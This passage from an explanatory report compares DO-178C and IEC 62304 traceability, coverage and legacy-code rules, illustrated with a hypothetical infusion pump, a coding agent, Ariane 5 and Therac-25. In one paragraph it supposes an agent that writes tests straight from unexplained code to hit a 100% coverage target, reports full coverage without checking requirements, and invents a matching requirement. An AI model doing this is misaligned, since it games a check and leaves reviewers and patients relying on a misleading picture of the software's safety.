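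In Xu and Wu's projects, an agent that stopped to ask about each conflict would interrupt a developer four or five times over a small piece of work, though most repositories probably have fewer conflicts. Teams can save interruptions for matters where a wrong guess is dangerous or hard to reverse, and have the agent collect the rest in its final reply. Each answer can become a new row in the table so nobody has to give it twice. Known violations also need a record, or every session will report the same broken rule and people will stop reading the reports. Bun's temporary block size shows the risk, because it reached users even though an agent had flagged it in a comment.

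## How do avionics and medical standards tie code to requirements?

Avionics and medical device standards largely settle in advance which source prevails, a question the pump company had to work out for itself. Under these standards, engineers check code against approved requirements and keep records to show that they did. The main avionics standard is DO-178C, and the main one for medical software is IEC 62304. A real infusion pump would fall under IEC 62304, but DO-178C is more detailed, and applying its rules to the pump shows what each rule would catch.

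### DO-178C and its levels

RTCA, a US standards body, published DO-178C in 2011. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes the same content under the name ED-12C. The description of EUROCAE's November 2026 training course, *ED-12C Aviation Software Standards*, still presents ED-12C as the European reference standard.

The FAA, the US aviation regulator, accepts DO-178C as one way to show that airborne software complies with the regulations. Under its circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), which it still lists as active, a company may propose another way, but if it chooses DO-178C, it has to satisfy every objective for its software's level. Guidance from EASA, the European regulator, *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, matches the circular as closely as practicable.

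In DO-178C, an objective is a result that the company must demonstrate, such as "source code complies with low-level requirements". The standard also describes activities for reaching each objective, but these are only suggestions, according to *Explicate ’78*, a NASA reconstruction of the standard's implicit argument (Holloway and Graydon, 2018). A company that uses a coding agent therefore faces the same objectives as one that doesn't, although it may also have to qualify the agent as a tool.

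Aviation authorities have found that DO-178C doesn't work for machine-learning systems on board an aircraft, because nobody can trace a neural network's behaviour to requirements line by line (reviewed in Zietsman, 2026, *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*). The problem doesn't arise in the same way for a coding agent, because it runs on the ground and produces ordinary code that engineers can trace and test.

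Safety engineers assign the level in a separate process, based on the worst effect that a software failure could have on the aircraft.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Main additions at this level |
|---|---|---|
| E | None | No objectives |
| D | Minor | High-level requirements, tests against them, version control and quality assurance |
| C | Major | Low-level requirements, reviews of design and source code, statement coverage |
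| B | Hazardous | Decision coverage and independent verification of many results |
| A | Catastrophic | Modified condition/decision coverage, more independence, and checks on instructions that the compiler adds |

The largest step is from level D to level C. At level D, a company doesn't have to give the certifier evidence of its low-level requirements or source code. Pothon (2012), in *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B*, explains that this makes it easier to use off-the-shelf software, whose vendors often don't supply such data. Tests against high-level requirements are then the main link between the program and its specification. If an agent's code passed those tests for the wrong reason, the standard wouldn't require a code review that could reveal it.

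Level A adds little to level B, and Holloway and Graydon found that everything it adds concerns confidence in the evidence. The software needs no new properties, but the company must be surer that it has the ones level B requires.

### From system requirement to code

DO-178C describes software at several levels of detail. System requirements cover the whole product, including its hardware. High-level requirements state what the software must do, and low-level requirements are detailed enough for a programmer to write code from them without further information. The pump's blockage alarm might look like this:

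| Item | Pump example | What engineers check it against |
|---|---|---|
| System requirement | The pump alerts staff to a blocked tube within 30 seconds | The safety assessment, outside DO-178C |
| High-level requirement | SRS-112: the software raises an alarm within 30 seconds of a blockage | The system requirement |
| Low-level requirement | Turn the alarm on when the blockage timer reaches 30,000 milliseconds | SRS-112 |
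| Source code | A comparison of the timer with 30,000 | The low-level requirement |
| Compiled program | The software that runs on the pump | Both kinds of software requirement, by testing |

Suppose the company issues revision C of SRS-112 but forgets to update the low-level requirement, which still gives 60,000 milliseconds. The old code matches the requirement directly above it, so a reviewer who compares those two finds nothing wrong. Someone would catch the mistake only by comparing the low-level requirement with SRS-112 or testing the program against SRS-112. A coding agent given only the low-level requirement would be following an approved document and still write a 60-second alarm.

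Trace links show reviewers which items to compare. Reviewers can follow them from requirements down to code and tests to find requirements that nobody has implemented or tested, or from code up to requirements to find code that has no matching requirement. Zietsman points out that such code counts against the company in certification even if it works correctly.

DO-178C requires the links to work in both directions but doesn't prescribe their format. According to Pothon, three further sets of links cover testing. Links between requirements and test cases show whether every requirement has a test. Links between test cases and test procedures, the detailed instructions for running the cases, show whether every case has a procedure. Links between procedures and results show whether engineers ran every procedure.

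*CertiA360* (Macedo, Fernandes and Ribeiro, 2025) describes keeping all this up to date by hand as laborious and error-prone, and proposes a tool to automate part of the work. A link also records only that two items belong together. The pump's timer could be correctly linked to SRS-112 and still contain the wrong number, and a reviewer would have to read both the requirement and the code to notice.

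Version control helps here, and DO-178C requires it from level D upwards. The company has to label each version of each item and establish baselines, which are approved sets of versions that belong together. Holloway and Graydon explain that without baselines, nobody could tell which version of one item informed another. If the timer's link points only to "SRS-112", it still looks valid after the company issues revision C, whereas a script can flag a link to "SRS-112, revision B" as out of date.

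Instruction files such as AGENTS.md have no comparable protection. Zietsman looked at standards and guidance in nine regulated sectors, including aviation and healthcare, and found none that requires such a file to define how to verify its claims or when those claims expire. An agent may be given a reviewed and approved requirement along with instructions for using it that nobody has reviewed or approved.

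### Tests written from requirements

Engineers working to DO-178C write tests from requirements, then do two analyses in order. Requirements coverage analysis checks whether each requirement has suitable tests. These must include robustness tests, which use abnormal conditions such as a pressure reading outside the sensor's range. Structural coverage analysis then measures how much of the code those tests exercised.

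*A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), a guide from NASA and its partners to the previous edition, DO-178B, quotes the standards committee's explanation of why tests written from the code don't count. People who start from the code tend to take whatever the program does as the expected result, as language models now do when they write tests that enforce faults. They also can't find a requirement that nobody implemented, because there is no code to start from.

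The existing pump test shows how the bias can enter a sensible-looking test. It checks that the alarm is off at 59 seconds and on at 60. Revision B required an alarm within 60 seconds, which supports the second check but not the first, since an alarm at 45 seconds would also comply. Unless another requirement limits early alarms, somebody probably took the first check from the program. A reviewer who asked which requirement the first check came from could remove that check before it caused a correct timer to fail.

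A second safeguard is independence, which means that whoever verifies an item did not produce it. Holloway and Graydon list ten objectives that first require independence at level B, including the checks that source code complies with low-level requirements and that high-level requirements comply with system requirements. Level A requires it for more objectives. For tests of low-level requirements, independence also means that the person who writes the tests did not write the code. An agent that writes a function and then its tests in the same session would not meet that condition.

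### Looking for code that no requirement explains

Tests written from requirements can show that a program does what it should, but they reveal little about what else it does. Different programmers or agents write different code for the same requirement, and some of that code may do things nobody asked for. Requirements-based tests may never run it. To look for such code, engineers use structural coverage analysis, in which a tool records which parts of the code run during the tests and engineers investigate the parts that didn't.

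The pump's program has to decide when to start the blockage timer. High pressure means a blocked tube only when the pump is pushing liquid, either to deliver a drug (pumping) or to fill the tube beforehand (priming). The requirement is therefore to start the timer when

pressure high AND (pumping OR priming)

The whole expression is a decision, and its three parts are conditions. Each condition can be true (1) or false (0), so there are eight combinations. In the combination 110, for example, pressure is high and the pump is pumping but not priming.

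DO-178C uses three increasingly strict measures of test coverage. Statement coverage requires the tests to run every statement at least once. Decision coverage also requires them to make every decision come out both true and false. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) adds the requirement that they show each condition can change its decision's outcome by itself.

| Measure | Required at levels | Tests that suffice for this decision | A mistake that these tests would miss |
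|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | A, B, C | 110 | OR written in place of AND |
| Decision coverage | A, B | 110, 010 | Checking the pressure alone |
| MC/DC | A | 110, 010, 100, 101 | Requiring exactly one of pumping and priming |

The four tests for MC/DC have these expected results, which come from the requirement:

| Test | Pressure high | Pumping | Priming | Timer starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
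| 110 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 010 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 100 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 101 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 110 and 010 differ only in pressure, and the outcome changes, so pressure independently affects the outcome. Tests 110 and 100 show the same for pumping, and tests 100 and 101 show it for priming. These four tests cover all three conditions, so the other four combinations are unnecessary.

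In general, a decision with n separate conditions needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC, whereas trying every combination takes 2ⁿ. The difference is trivial for the pump but can be large in aircraft software. Hayhurst and colleagues give counts for some 20,000 logical expressions in the software of five pieces of airborne equipment. About four-fifths had a single condition, but two had at least 36. Trying every combination of 36 conditions at 100 tests a second would take about 22 years, while MC/DC could need as few as 37 tests.

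The drawback is that these tests can miss some mistakes. If a programmer mistakenly required exactly one of pumping and priming to be true, the code would still pass all four tests with full MC/DC. Only a test with both conditions true would reveal the mistake, and Hayhurst and colleagues suggest that engineers consider including it.

Some decisions contain the same condition twice, as in (A and B) or (A and C), so one A cannot change without the other. The definition in DO-178C therefore allows other conditions to change too, provided they could not have affected the outcome. According to Pothon, certifiers had already accepted this method under the previous edition.

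MC/DC can expose unexplained code that the weaker measures miss. Suppose an earlier developer added a demonstration mode for trade fairs, and the decision in the code became

pressure high AND (pumping OR priming) AND NOT demo mode

No requirement mentions a demo mode, so no test written from the requirements turns it on. The pump still passes all four tests, which run every statement and produce both outcomes, so statement and decision coverage are complete. MC/DC is incomplete because no test has shown that demo mode affects the outcome. At level A, an engineer would have to ask why the condition is there. At level C, a pump that can silently lose its blockage alarm could pass the coverage analysis, leaving code review as the main chance to catch the problem.

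In an example from Hayhurst and colleagues, coverage analysis also finds a coding error after every test has passed. The requirement is A and (B xor C), where xor means exactly one of the two is true, but the programmer types B in place of A. Four approved tests, which would have achieved MC/DC on the correct code, all produce the expected results on the faulty code. Coverage analysis shows that they have not fully exercised the xor, so an engineer returns to the requirement to write another test. A test with A and C true and B false exposes the error, because the requirement gives true and the program gives false.

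From level C upwards, engineers also check how well the tests exercised the connections between components. For the pump, that would include the connection between low-flow mode and the blockage monitor. This check addresses a weakness of coding agents, whose programs in *SpecBench* often failed when separate features had to share information.

### What to do about code that the tests missed

Uncovered code is a question for engineers to answer, and DO-178C allows several answers.

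| What they find | What they do | Pump example |
|---|---|---|
| A missing test | Write it from the requirement | SRS requires the timer to start during priming, but no test primes the pump |
| A missing or inadequate requirement | Correct the requirements, then test against them | The alarm gets louder if nobody responds, which the company wants but never wrote down |
| Extraneous code, which exists because of an error | Remove it and assess the effect | The leftover demo mode |
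| Deactivated code, which is there on purpose but not for use in this product | Show that it can't run by accident, or test it in the configuration that uses it | Support for a sensor fitted only to another model |

Dead code is a kind of extraneous code that the compiled program can never run. Pothon notes one exception to the removal rule, which lets extraneous code stay in the source files if the company shows that it is absent from the compiled program and has procedures to keep it out of later releases. Deactivated code, unlike extraneous code, has its own requirements. Engineers have to plan for it from the start and design a mechanism to prevent it from running unintentionally.

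When the tests miss a piece of code, writing a test from that code would raise the coverage figure without showing whether any requirement calls for the code. DO-178C therefore counts only tests based on requirements. A coding agent told only to reach 100% coverage could easily read the demo mode's code, write a test confirming that demo mode silences the alarm, and report full coverage without checking the requirements.

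It could also write a requirement for the demo mode. The records would then look complete, with a requirement, code, a test and links between them, although the requirement came from the code. Only somebody with authority over the specification can decide whether a requirement is missing or the code is extraneous.

### Why derived requirements go to the safety assessment

Designers often have good reasons to add behaviour that no higher-level requirement calls for. DO-178C calls the resulting requirements "derived". A derived requirement may have no link to a higher-level requirement, but Pothon explains that a requirement with such a link also counts as derived if it specifies behaviour beyond what the higher-level one contains.

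Suppose the pump's motor causes a brief jump in pressure whenever it starts. To prevent false alarms, a designer adds a low-level requirement to ignore the pressure sensor for two seconds after each start. This works at ordinary flow, where the motor runs continuously. But in low-flow mode, the motor might run for only one second at a time, so the software would ignore every reading taken while the motor was running, and a blockage might never set off the alarm.

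The code would match its requirement, and tests written from that requirement would pass. A programmer might not suspect a problem, but a safety engineer who knows how nurses use the pump might. Safety engineers base their original assessment on what they know of the system, and a derived requirement adds behaviour they haven't considered. DO-178C therefore requires the company to record the reason for each derived requirement and to pass the requirement and the reason to the people responsible for the system, including those who assess its safety. For high-level requirements, this rule applies even at level D.

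The process depends on somebody recognising the decision as a requirement. Hayhurst and colleagues warn that if the company doesn't document a derived requirement properly, there will probably be no test for it, and requirements coverage analysis will have no way to detect the omission.

This is a particular risk with coding agents, which settle many details as they work. An agent that copies the 60-second limit into low-flow mode, or chooses 45 seconds because it seems reasonable, has in effect introduced a derived requirement. Structural coverage analysis may not find it, since tests of low-flow mode could run every line. The agent would have to list the choice and its reason so that someone could pass them on. This list would resemble the list of departures that Wang and Zhang's SATISFIX calls for, but it would also have to include choices on points the specification doesn't cover.

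### A 60-second alarm with full coverage

Full structural coverage doesn't show that the numbers in a program are right. The code that turns on the pump's alarm compares the timer with a limit. MC/DC requires one test where such a comparison is true and one where it is false. Hayhurst and colleagues give the example of a requirement that a value be at most 5,000. Tests with −30,000 and 30,000 achieve full coverage, but a program with a limit of 500 would also pass them.

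They recommend testing just below the limit, exactly at it and just above it. For the pump, that would expose a typing error such as 600 seconds, but not an outdated limit. An engineer or agent working from revision B would test at 59, 60 and 61 seconds, and the old program would pass every time. Coverage would be complete and every link would have a target. Only a test written from revision C would fail, because it would check that the alarm is on at 30 seconds.

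The same limitation applies to the system requirements. Holloway and Graydon observe that DO-178C relies fundamentally on these requirements and on a separate safety process. If the company had approved 60 seconds by mistake, it could meet every software objective and patients would still be at risk.

DO-178C also doesn't usually explain why its objectives are sufficient. When Holloway and Graydon tried to reconstruct the reasoning from the objectives to the conclusion that the software is acceptable, they repeatedly found none in the standard or its supporting documents, so they had to simply state that meeting the objectives is enough. The case for DO-178C rests largely on experience. In Pothon's account, the committee that revised it kept the basic principles because years of use had shown their value. That is a respectable reason, but the experience comes from software that people wrote,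 and agents may make different mistakes.

### IEC 62304 and risk controls

IEC 62304, published in 2006 and amended in 2015, covers the development and maintenance of medical device software. Companies use it with ISO 14971, the standard for managing the risks of medical devices. Like DO-178C, it requires more where a failure could do more harm.

| Class | Harm to which the software could contribute | Main additions |
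|---|---|---|
| A | None, or only an acceptable risk | Software requirements and tests of the whole software system |
| B | Non-serious injury | Software architecture, verification of individual units, integration tests |
| C | Death or serious injury | Detailed design of each unit and stricter criteria for accepting it |

Under the amended standard, a software system's class depends partly on protection outside the software, so a separate hardware alarm might put the pump's software in a lower class. Without one, a late blockage alarm could contribute to a patient's death, and the software would belong in class C.

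*From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) uses an infusion pump to show why medical safety analysis is difficult. The hazards it lists include wrong flow rates, delayed detection of a blockage, and misleading alarms. It adds that the same technical failure can have different consequences for different patients, since a minute without a drug may be dangerous for only some of them.

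IEC 62304 connects requirements to the risks behind them. For every class, the development plan must provide for tracing between system requirements, software requirements, software system tests, and risk controls implemented in software, which are measures that make harm less likely or less severe. For classes B and C, the company must also trace each hazardous situation to the part of the software involved, then to the specific software cause, the risk control, and the evidence that the control works.

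For the pump, the hazardous situation is that a patient receives no drug and nobody notices. The cause is a late or missing alarm from the software's blockage monitor, and the risk control is the 30-second limit. SRS-112 states that limit, and a test with a blocked tube verifies it.

This chain can supply the reason for the 30-second limit and any later decision to go back to 60, both of which the repository lacked. An agent with access to the risk file could report whether the evidence points to a mistake in the code or in the document, but a person would still have to approve the change.

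According to Gangopadhyay and colleagues, a manufacturer that changes a requirement or updates its software also has to assess which safety records the change affects and whether the change calls for more risk controls or verification. The company should therefore have checked the old timer and its test as soon as Revision C was approved.

The IEC has been working on a second edition. An earlier draft failed to win approval in 2021, and work later resumed. A company starting a new device should check which edition its regulators recognise.

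### What the FDA asks to see

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before they go on sale. Its 2023 guidance, *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions*, recommends enhanced documentation for devices whose software could create a probable risk of death or serious injury if it failed, and basic documentation for the rest.

The FDA wants companies to judge this risk before considering any risk controls, whereas IEC 62304 lets them count controls outside the software. A hardware alarm might therefore lower the pump's class under IEC 62304 without changing the documentation the FDA expects. The pump would very probably need enhanced documentation with or without the alarm.

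At both levels, a submission includes the software requirements, the risk management file, an architecture diagram, a list of known unresolved faults, and system-level test plans and results. It should give enough information for a reviewer to trace the requirements to the risk file, the design and the tests. Enhanced documentation adds a detailed design, including how it implements the requirements, and lower-level test plans and results.

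The test reports give both expected and observed results, so a reviewer who compared the pump's requirements with its test report could see that SRS-112 calls for 30 seconds but the test expects 60. Because the FDA doesn't normally ask for source code, that comparison may be its best chance to notice the conflict.

### How the two standards compare

| Matter | DO-178C | IEC 62304 |
|---|---|---|
| Links from requirements to code | Down to low-level requirements and source code, from level C | Mainly between requirements, tests and risk controls |
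| Structural coverage | A set measure for each of levels A to C | No set measure |
| Independent verification | Required for more objectives at higher levels | No comparable list of objectives |
| Connection to safety | Derived requirements go to a separate safety process | Links connect hazards to software, risk controls and tests |

DO-178C is much better than IEC 62304 for finding code that no requirement explains. IEC 62304 has no rule on structural coverage, so a class C medical device could contain the pump's demo mode without breaking one. The company could add coverage to its own criteria for accepting code, and would have good reason to if an agent were writing that code.

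IEC 62304 preserves the reason for a requirement better than DO-178C does. DO-178C requires a recorded reason for derived requirements, but the links from a hazard to an ordinary requirement like SRS-112 are largely kept in the separate safety process. Those links are more useful than any coverage figure to a developer or agent deciding whether 30 or 60 seconds is right. A company can use both approaches, measuring coverage as an avionics team would and tracing its alarm limits to the harm they are meant to prevent.

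## What do the standards demand of code older than its requirements?

DO-178C and IEC 62304 describe a development process that starts with requirements and ends with code. But most aviation software projects derive from existing systems, according to *Software Reuse*, a chapter in a textbook on avionics software, and medical companies still sell devices that predate IEC 62304. Both standards therefore let a company keep old code if it checks the code against the product's current requirements.

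### Legacy software in medical devices

IEC's *Medical device software* (2015), an amendment to IEC 62304, added clause 4.4 on legacy software. The term is narrower than "legacy code" and covers only medical device software that a company legally put on the market and still sells, but for which it lacks enough evidence of compliance with the current standard.

Johner Institut's *Legacy Software* (2017), a guide from a German consultancy, puts the cutoff for the legacy clause at March 2010, because companies didn't have to follow IEC 62304 before then. Software first sold after that without meeting the standard was not legally on the market, so the clause doesn't cover it, even if it is old or lacks documents.

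Suppose the infusion pump went on sale in 2008. Instead of redoing the whole development process, the company may take four steps:

1. Review field experience and risk. The company assesses reports of incidents and near incidents from its staff and users, then analyses the risks of continuing to use the software. This includes asking whether the risk controls in the software are still valid.
2. Find the gaps. It compares its documents with those the standard requires for software requirements, architecture, system testing and risk management. It checks that the existing documents still hold, estimates how much risk each missing one would remove, and decides which to produce.
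3. Close the gaps. It writes and carries out a plan for producing those documents. Where it already has objective evidence, it can use that instead of repeating the work.
4. Record the decision. It documents the version of the software and the reasons for continuing to use it.

Johner Institut's guide suggests that a company that finds no unacceptable risk only has to justify its decision. This slightly understates the requirement, because the clause requires at least system test records in every case.

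The first step should catch the pump's outdated timer, because the alarm limit is a risk control and revision C changed which limits are valid. The test records give the company another chance to catch it, because they must identify the version tested and refer to the expected results. But the company could file the old test's results and have complete records for a 60-second alarm. It would notice the problem only if it checked, as the second step requires, whether the old test was still valid.

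The comparison leaves out detailed design and unit testing, so nobody has to read the old code line by line. A fault that users and system tests have never triggered can remain undetected after all four steps.

The code may influence the requirements in one respect. A note to the clause advises companies to include in the software requirements any risk controls they find in legacy software. If the pump had an undocumented check that stopped the motor at dangerous pressures, the company should write a requirement for it, so that a later developer or agent doesn't remove the check as unexplained code. The company would still have to decide whether the check was right.

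The clause offers much less relief once a company changes the software. Changes have to follow the standard's ordinary maintenance process, which can require architecture, design and several levels of testing. In its guide, Johner Institut questions what advantage is left. An agent adding low-flow mode would therefore work under the ordinary rules, even if the rest of the pump's software counted as legacy.

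This arrangement will probably last for some time. In July 2026, the Johner Institute said it expected no final draft of the second edition before 2028. An earlier draft kept the legacy clause but renumbered it.

### Software of unknown provenance

A company may also have doubts about only one component. IEC 62304 calls such a component SOUP, for "software of unknown provenance". AAMI's *Medical device software* (2016), the US edition of the standard, gives the full definition, which covers both generally available software not developed for the device, such as an off-the-shelf operating system, and previously developed components without adequate records of how they were developed. The pump's blockage timer would fit the second description if the company had lost the timer's development records. A company cannot avoid the standard by calling a device's entire software system SOUP.

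According to Johner Institut's guide, the company has to identify the component, state what the device requires of it and what the component needs to work, and monitor bug reports and release notes for safety problems. It doesn't have to reconstruct the component's history. The requirements come from the device. For the blockage timer, the company would write "30 seconds" because SRS-112 calls for it, then discover that the component doesn't comply.

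Code that an agent writes today shouldn't become SOUP, because the company is developing it for the device and can keep records during development. If the company doesn't keep them, a later team may inherit a component that meets the second definition of SOUP.

### Previously developed software in avionics

Section 12.1 of DO-178C covers previously developed software. According to the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), it has separate subsections for changes to the software itself, the aircraft, the application or development environment, and the development baseline. The baseline subsection covers old records that don't meet the needs of the new project, for instance because the software now has a higher level.

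| What changes | What the company has to do |
|---|---|
| The software | Review the safety assessment, analyse the effects on other requirements and connected components, and verify every affected part again |
| The aircraft | Assess safety in the new aircraft. If the software level and applicable regulations stay the same and the software needs no changes, no further work is necessary |
| The compiler or its settings | Check whether earlier test results still apply, because the compiled program may differ |
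| The processor | Repeat the tests and reviews of how the software works with the hardware |
| The software around it | Verify the connections to the new software |
| The level, to a stricter one | Compare the old records with the objectives for the new level and fill the gaps |

Old results may no longer hold after a change of processor. If the pump's timer counted processor cycles, a processor twice as fast would cut 60 seconds to 30. The alarm would then meet revision C by accident, but other time limits based on the same count would be wrong.

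When records are missing, DO-178C allows companies to reverse engineer the requirements and design from the code. A coding agent could do much of this quickly, but people would still have to compare the result with the system requirements and approve it, as with any requirement that comes from the code.

Using an agent may itself count as a change. The FAA's *AC 20-115D*, the circular that accepts DO-178C, lets some companies develop new software with processes the agency accepted under an earlier edition. One condition is that neither the processes nor the development environment has changed significantly, and the company should support this with an analysis. EASA sets the same condition. Replacing programmers with a coding agent for much of the work would probably be a significant change, although neither text mentions agents.

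### Ariane 5: old code in a new rocket

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up on its first flight on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began. The inquiry board's report, *ARIANE 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traces the failure to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The system's software was almost the same as on Ariane 4.

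Part of that software aligned the system before launch. On earlier Ariane rockets, it kept running for 50 seconds after the system entered flight mode, so that if the countdown stopped in its last seconds, the launch team could restart the countdown without repeating an alignment that took 45 minutes or more. The feature had been useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need it, but the project kept it "for commonality reasons". The board presumed that people had thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4.

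After lift-off, the alignment results were meaningless, but the software kept calculating them. It converted one value, related to horizontal velocity, to a 16-bit integer, which has a maximum of 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the value became too large and the conversion failed. The processor shut down, as its specification required for any such error. The backup unit ran the same software and had already failed in the same way. As Lions explains, the main computer then interpreted diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles, which turned the rocket so sharply that it broke up.

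In Zave and Jackson's model, the program met its specification (P ⊨ S). The board found that the supplier had followed the specification it was given. But the specification ensured a safe flight only if the rocket flew roughly like Ariane 4, and that assumption about the world (W) was false for Ariane 5. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements. They treated success on Ariane 4 as authoritative, and nothing in the specification gave anyone a reason to question it. A coding agent that followed this specification could have reproduced the fault.

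Engineers had looked for errors of this kind and found seven variables whose conversion could fail. They protected four and left three unprotected because the processor's workload was supposed to stay below 80%. They reasoned that those three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The board found no sign that anyone had used trajectory data to check this, and no explanation of the decision in the source code.

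Engineers would have found the fault on the ground if they had put the unit on a turntable and fed it simulated acceleration signals for the planned Ariane 5 flight. According to Lions, the main reason nobody ran this test was that the trajectory was missing from the specification. The project had also planned to include the real units in simulations of the complete flight, but decided in 1992 to use software models instead.

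Even if DO-178C had governed the rocket, its rule for a change of aircraft would have helped only if the new safety assessment had considered the trajectory. Otherwise the software level would have stayed the same, the code would have needed no changes, and the company would not have had to do anything more.

### Therac-25: old code without the old hardware

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, some of them fatal. Leveson points out in *Medical Devices* that what is known about the software's development is incomplete because there was never an official investigation.

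The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays, which it produced by firing a much stronger electron beam at a metal target. If the strong beam came on with the target out of the way, the patient received a massive overdose. On an earlier model, the Therac-20, independent circuits and mechanical interlocks guarded against this. The Therac-25 relied more on software, which its programmers had developed from that of the even older Therac-6. They also reused some Therac-20 routines, apparently without the company's quality assurance manager knowing.

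In two Therac-25 accidents in Texas in 1986, the operator selected X-rays by mistake and quickly changed the entry to electrons. If an operator finished editing within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets, the software could miss the change and leave the machine in a dangerous combination of settings. The same error was also in the Therac-20, where it blew fuses and tripped circuit breakers because the hardware stopped the beam. The Therac-20's good record therefore reflected both its software and its interlocks, and the Therac-25 inherited only the software.

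The Therac-25's manufacturer treated past use as evidence that the code was safe. *The Therac-25 Incidents* notes that the company's first safety analysis left out the software, even though the software had nearly full responsibility for safety. There was also little written specification to check the code against. A 1986 FDA memo complained of an apparent lack of documentation on the software's specifications and test plan.

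The most promising check would have been to list every hardware protection that the new machine lacked and ask what replaced it. This would have shown that a single software error could now harm a patient, which was reason enough to restore independent protection. It might not have found the eight-second error, which was easy to miss in testing.

Unlike Ariane 5, the Therac-25 accidents involved coding errors, which Leveson and Turner considered fairly unusual. They wrote that most computer-related accidents come from faults in the requirements, such as omissions and badly handled environmental conditions. Ariane 5 fits that description, and it is the harder case for a coding agent because reading the specification more carefully wouldn't have helped.

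### When an agent copies a precedent

Under both standards, a company may generally reuse old code once somebody has compared it with the current product's needs and recorded the result. An agent that copies a precedent also reuses old code, but usually nobody makes the comparison or keeps a record. If the pump's agent reuses the existing timer for low-flow mode, it has judged the timer suitable for a new use without telling anyone.

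The Therac-25 supports the case for keeping a record of reused code, since even the quality assurance manager didn't know what the programmers had reused. Ariane 5 shows that a record isn't enough. Its engineers had analysed the risky variables, and the partners had agreed which to protect, but that analysis failed because it didn't include the new rocket's flight path. The inquiry board therefore recommended searching the code for implicit assumptions about the values it would receive.

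A useful reuse record would therefore include the conditions under which the old code worked. For the pump, it could be short:

| Question | Entry for low-flow mode |
|---|---|
| What is the agent reusing? | The blockage timer from the current release |
| What does the specification require? | An alarm within 30 seconds (SRS-112, revision C) |
| Does the old code comply? | No, its limit is 60 seconds |
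| What does the old code assume? | Pressure behind a blockage rises as fast as it does at ordinary flow |
| Is that still true? | Unknown, so the engineer who signed revision C has to decide |

The last two rows matter even after somebody corrects the timer, because pressure may build up more slowly at low flow.

The comparison with formal reuse is limited because coding agents make far more decisions. A company might decide once in several years whether to keep an inertial reference system, whereas Xu and Wu's agents faced four or five choices in one small feature. Requiring a signed rationale for every variable name would be absurd and could also do harm. Lions found that the volume of documentation had obscured the crucial Ariane assumption from outside reviewers. The pump company should ask for a record only when the agent reuses something that could affect safety, such as a time limit,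 a unit of measurement or the handling of an error.

The standards also assume that a company can identify what it is reusing. A component has a name and a version, and DO-178C requires the company to track problems and changes in components that several products share. But an agent often copies a few lines or a coding habit rather than reusing a whole component. If low-flow mode calls the existing timer, one correction fixes both modes, but if the agent copies the timer's code into a new file, somebody could correct the original without ever learning about the copy. Agents should therefore call existing safety-related code where they can, and record where it came from when they have to copy it.

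Agents can make a first list of the code's assumptions with very little effort, an advantage the Ariane engineers lacked. The list may still omit the assumption that matters, because old code rarely states the conditions it depends on. But an agent reading the Ariane software could have seen that four of seven similar conversions were protected and three were not, and asked why.

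## Can trace links show that an agent worked from the specification?

A reuse record covers only the old code that an agent knows it is reusing. For the rest of a change, the standards rely on trace links. A coding agent can write hundreds of links in a few minutes. Whether they show which source the agent followed depends on what each link records and who checks it.

### Intact links and outdated content

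In *Spec-Driven Development*, a podcast episode from October 2026, Eisele gives an example involving IBM's coding agent Bob and a shopping cart policy. The design changed a period in the policy from 30 days to 90, but the code kept using 30. Every requirement ID remained connected, and the old tests still passed because their assertions, the statements that compare a result with the expected one, did not include the new number.

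In its simplest form, a trace link pairs a requirement's ID with a piece of code or a test. A script can confirm that both exist and that every requirement has a link, but not that the code or test complies with the requirement. The pump's link report would therefore have shown no problems either the day before revision C or the day after.

Formal methods can leave the same gap. In the same episode, Eisele describes checking a small Java inventory program in two ways. A model checker, which explores possible orders of events in a mathematical description, found an order that let two callers reserve the last item. A separate proof confirmed a rule about the arithmetic. Neither showed that the Java code matched the mathematical description, so that match still needed testing and review.

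### Requirements that the compiler checks

Most trace links are stored in a spreadsheet or a requirements tool, where deleting the linked code has no effect on the link. Schlathölter (2026), in *ReqToCode*, proposes moving the links into the program. A generator creates a code element, called a Traceable, for each approved requirement and stores the requirement's title, status and version in it. Developers refer to these elements in their code and tests. For example, the function that sounds the pump's alarm might contain `trace(SRS_112)`, and its test might contain `verifiesRequirement(SRS_112)`.

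The compiler treats such a line like any other reference, so the build fails if an agent cites a requirement number that it invented or that the company has deleted. The compiler doesn't check numbers in comments. When the company withdraws a requirement, developers first see warnings wherever the code refers to it. After a grace period, the generator deletes the element, and the program won't build until somebody has dealt with every reference. A script can also list the requirements that no code or no test refers to, for any version of the program.

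A requirement that changes but keeps its number produces a much weaker signal. In Schlathölter's example, a requirement to check the range of a sensor reading is extended to cover its unit. The old code still compiles, and the only signal is that the requirement changed on 18 February 2026, after the code last changed on 29 January. The pump would produce the same signal, because revision C is newer than the timer.

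That signal might disappear with the agent's first commit. If the agent edits the timer's function while adding low-flow mode but leaves the 60 unchanged, the code becomes newer than revision C. Schlathölter's system also reports code that is newer than its requirement, but this is true of almost all finished work, since developers normally write the code after the requirement. The dates show whether the code or the requirement changed last, but a reviewer needs to know whether anyone has compared them since.

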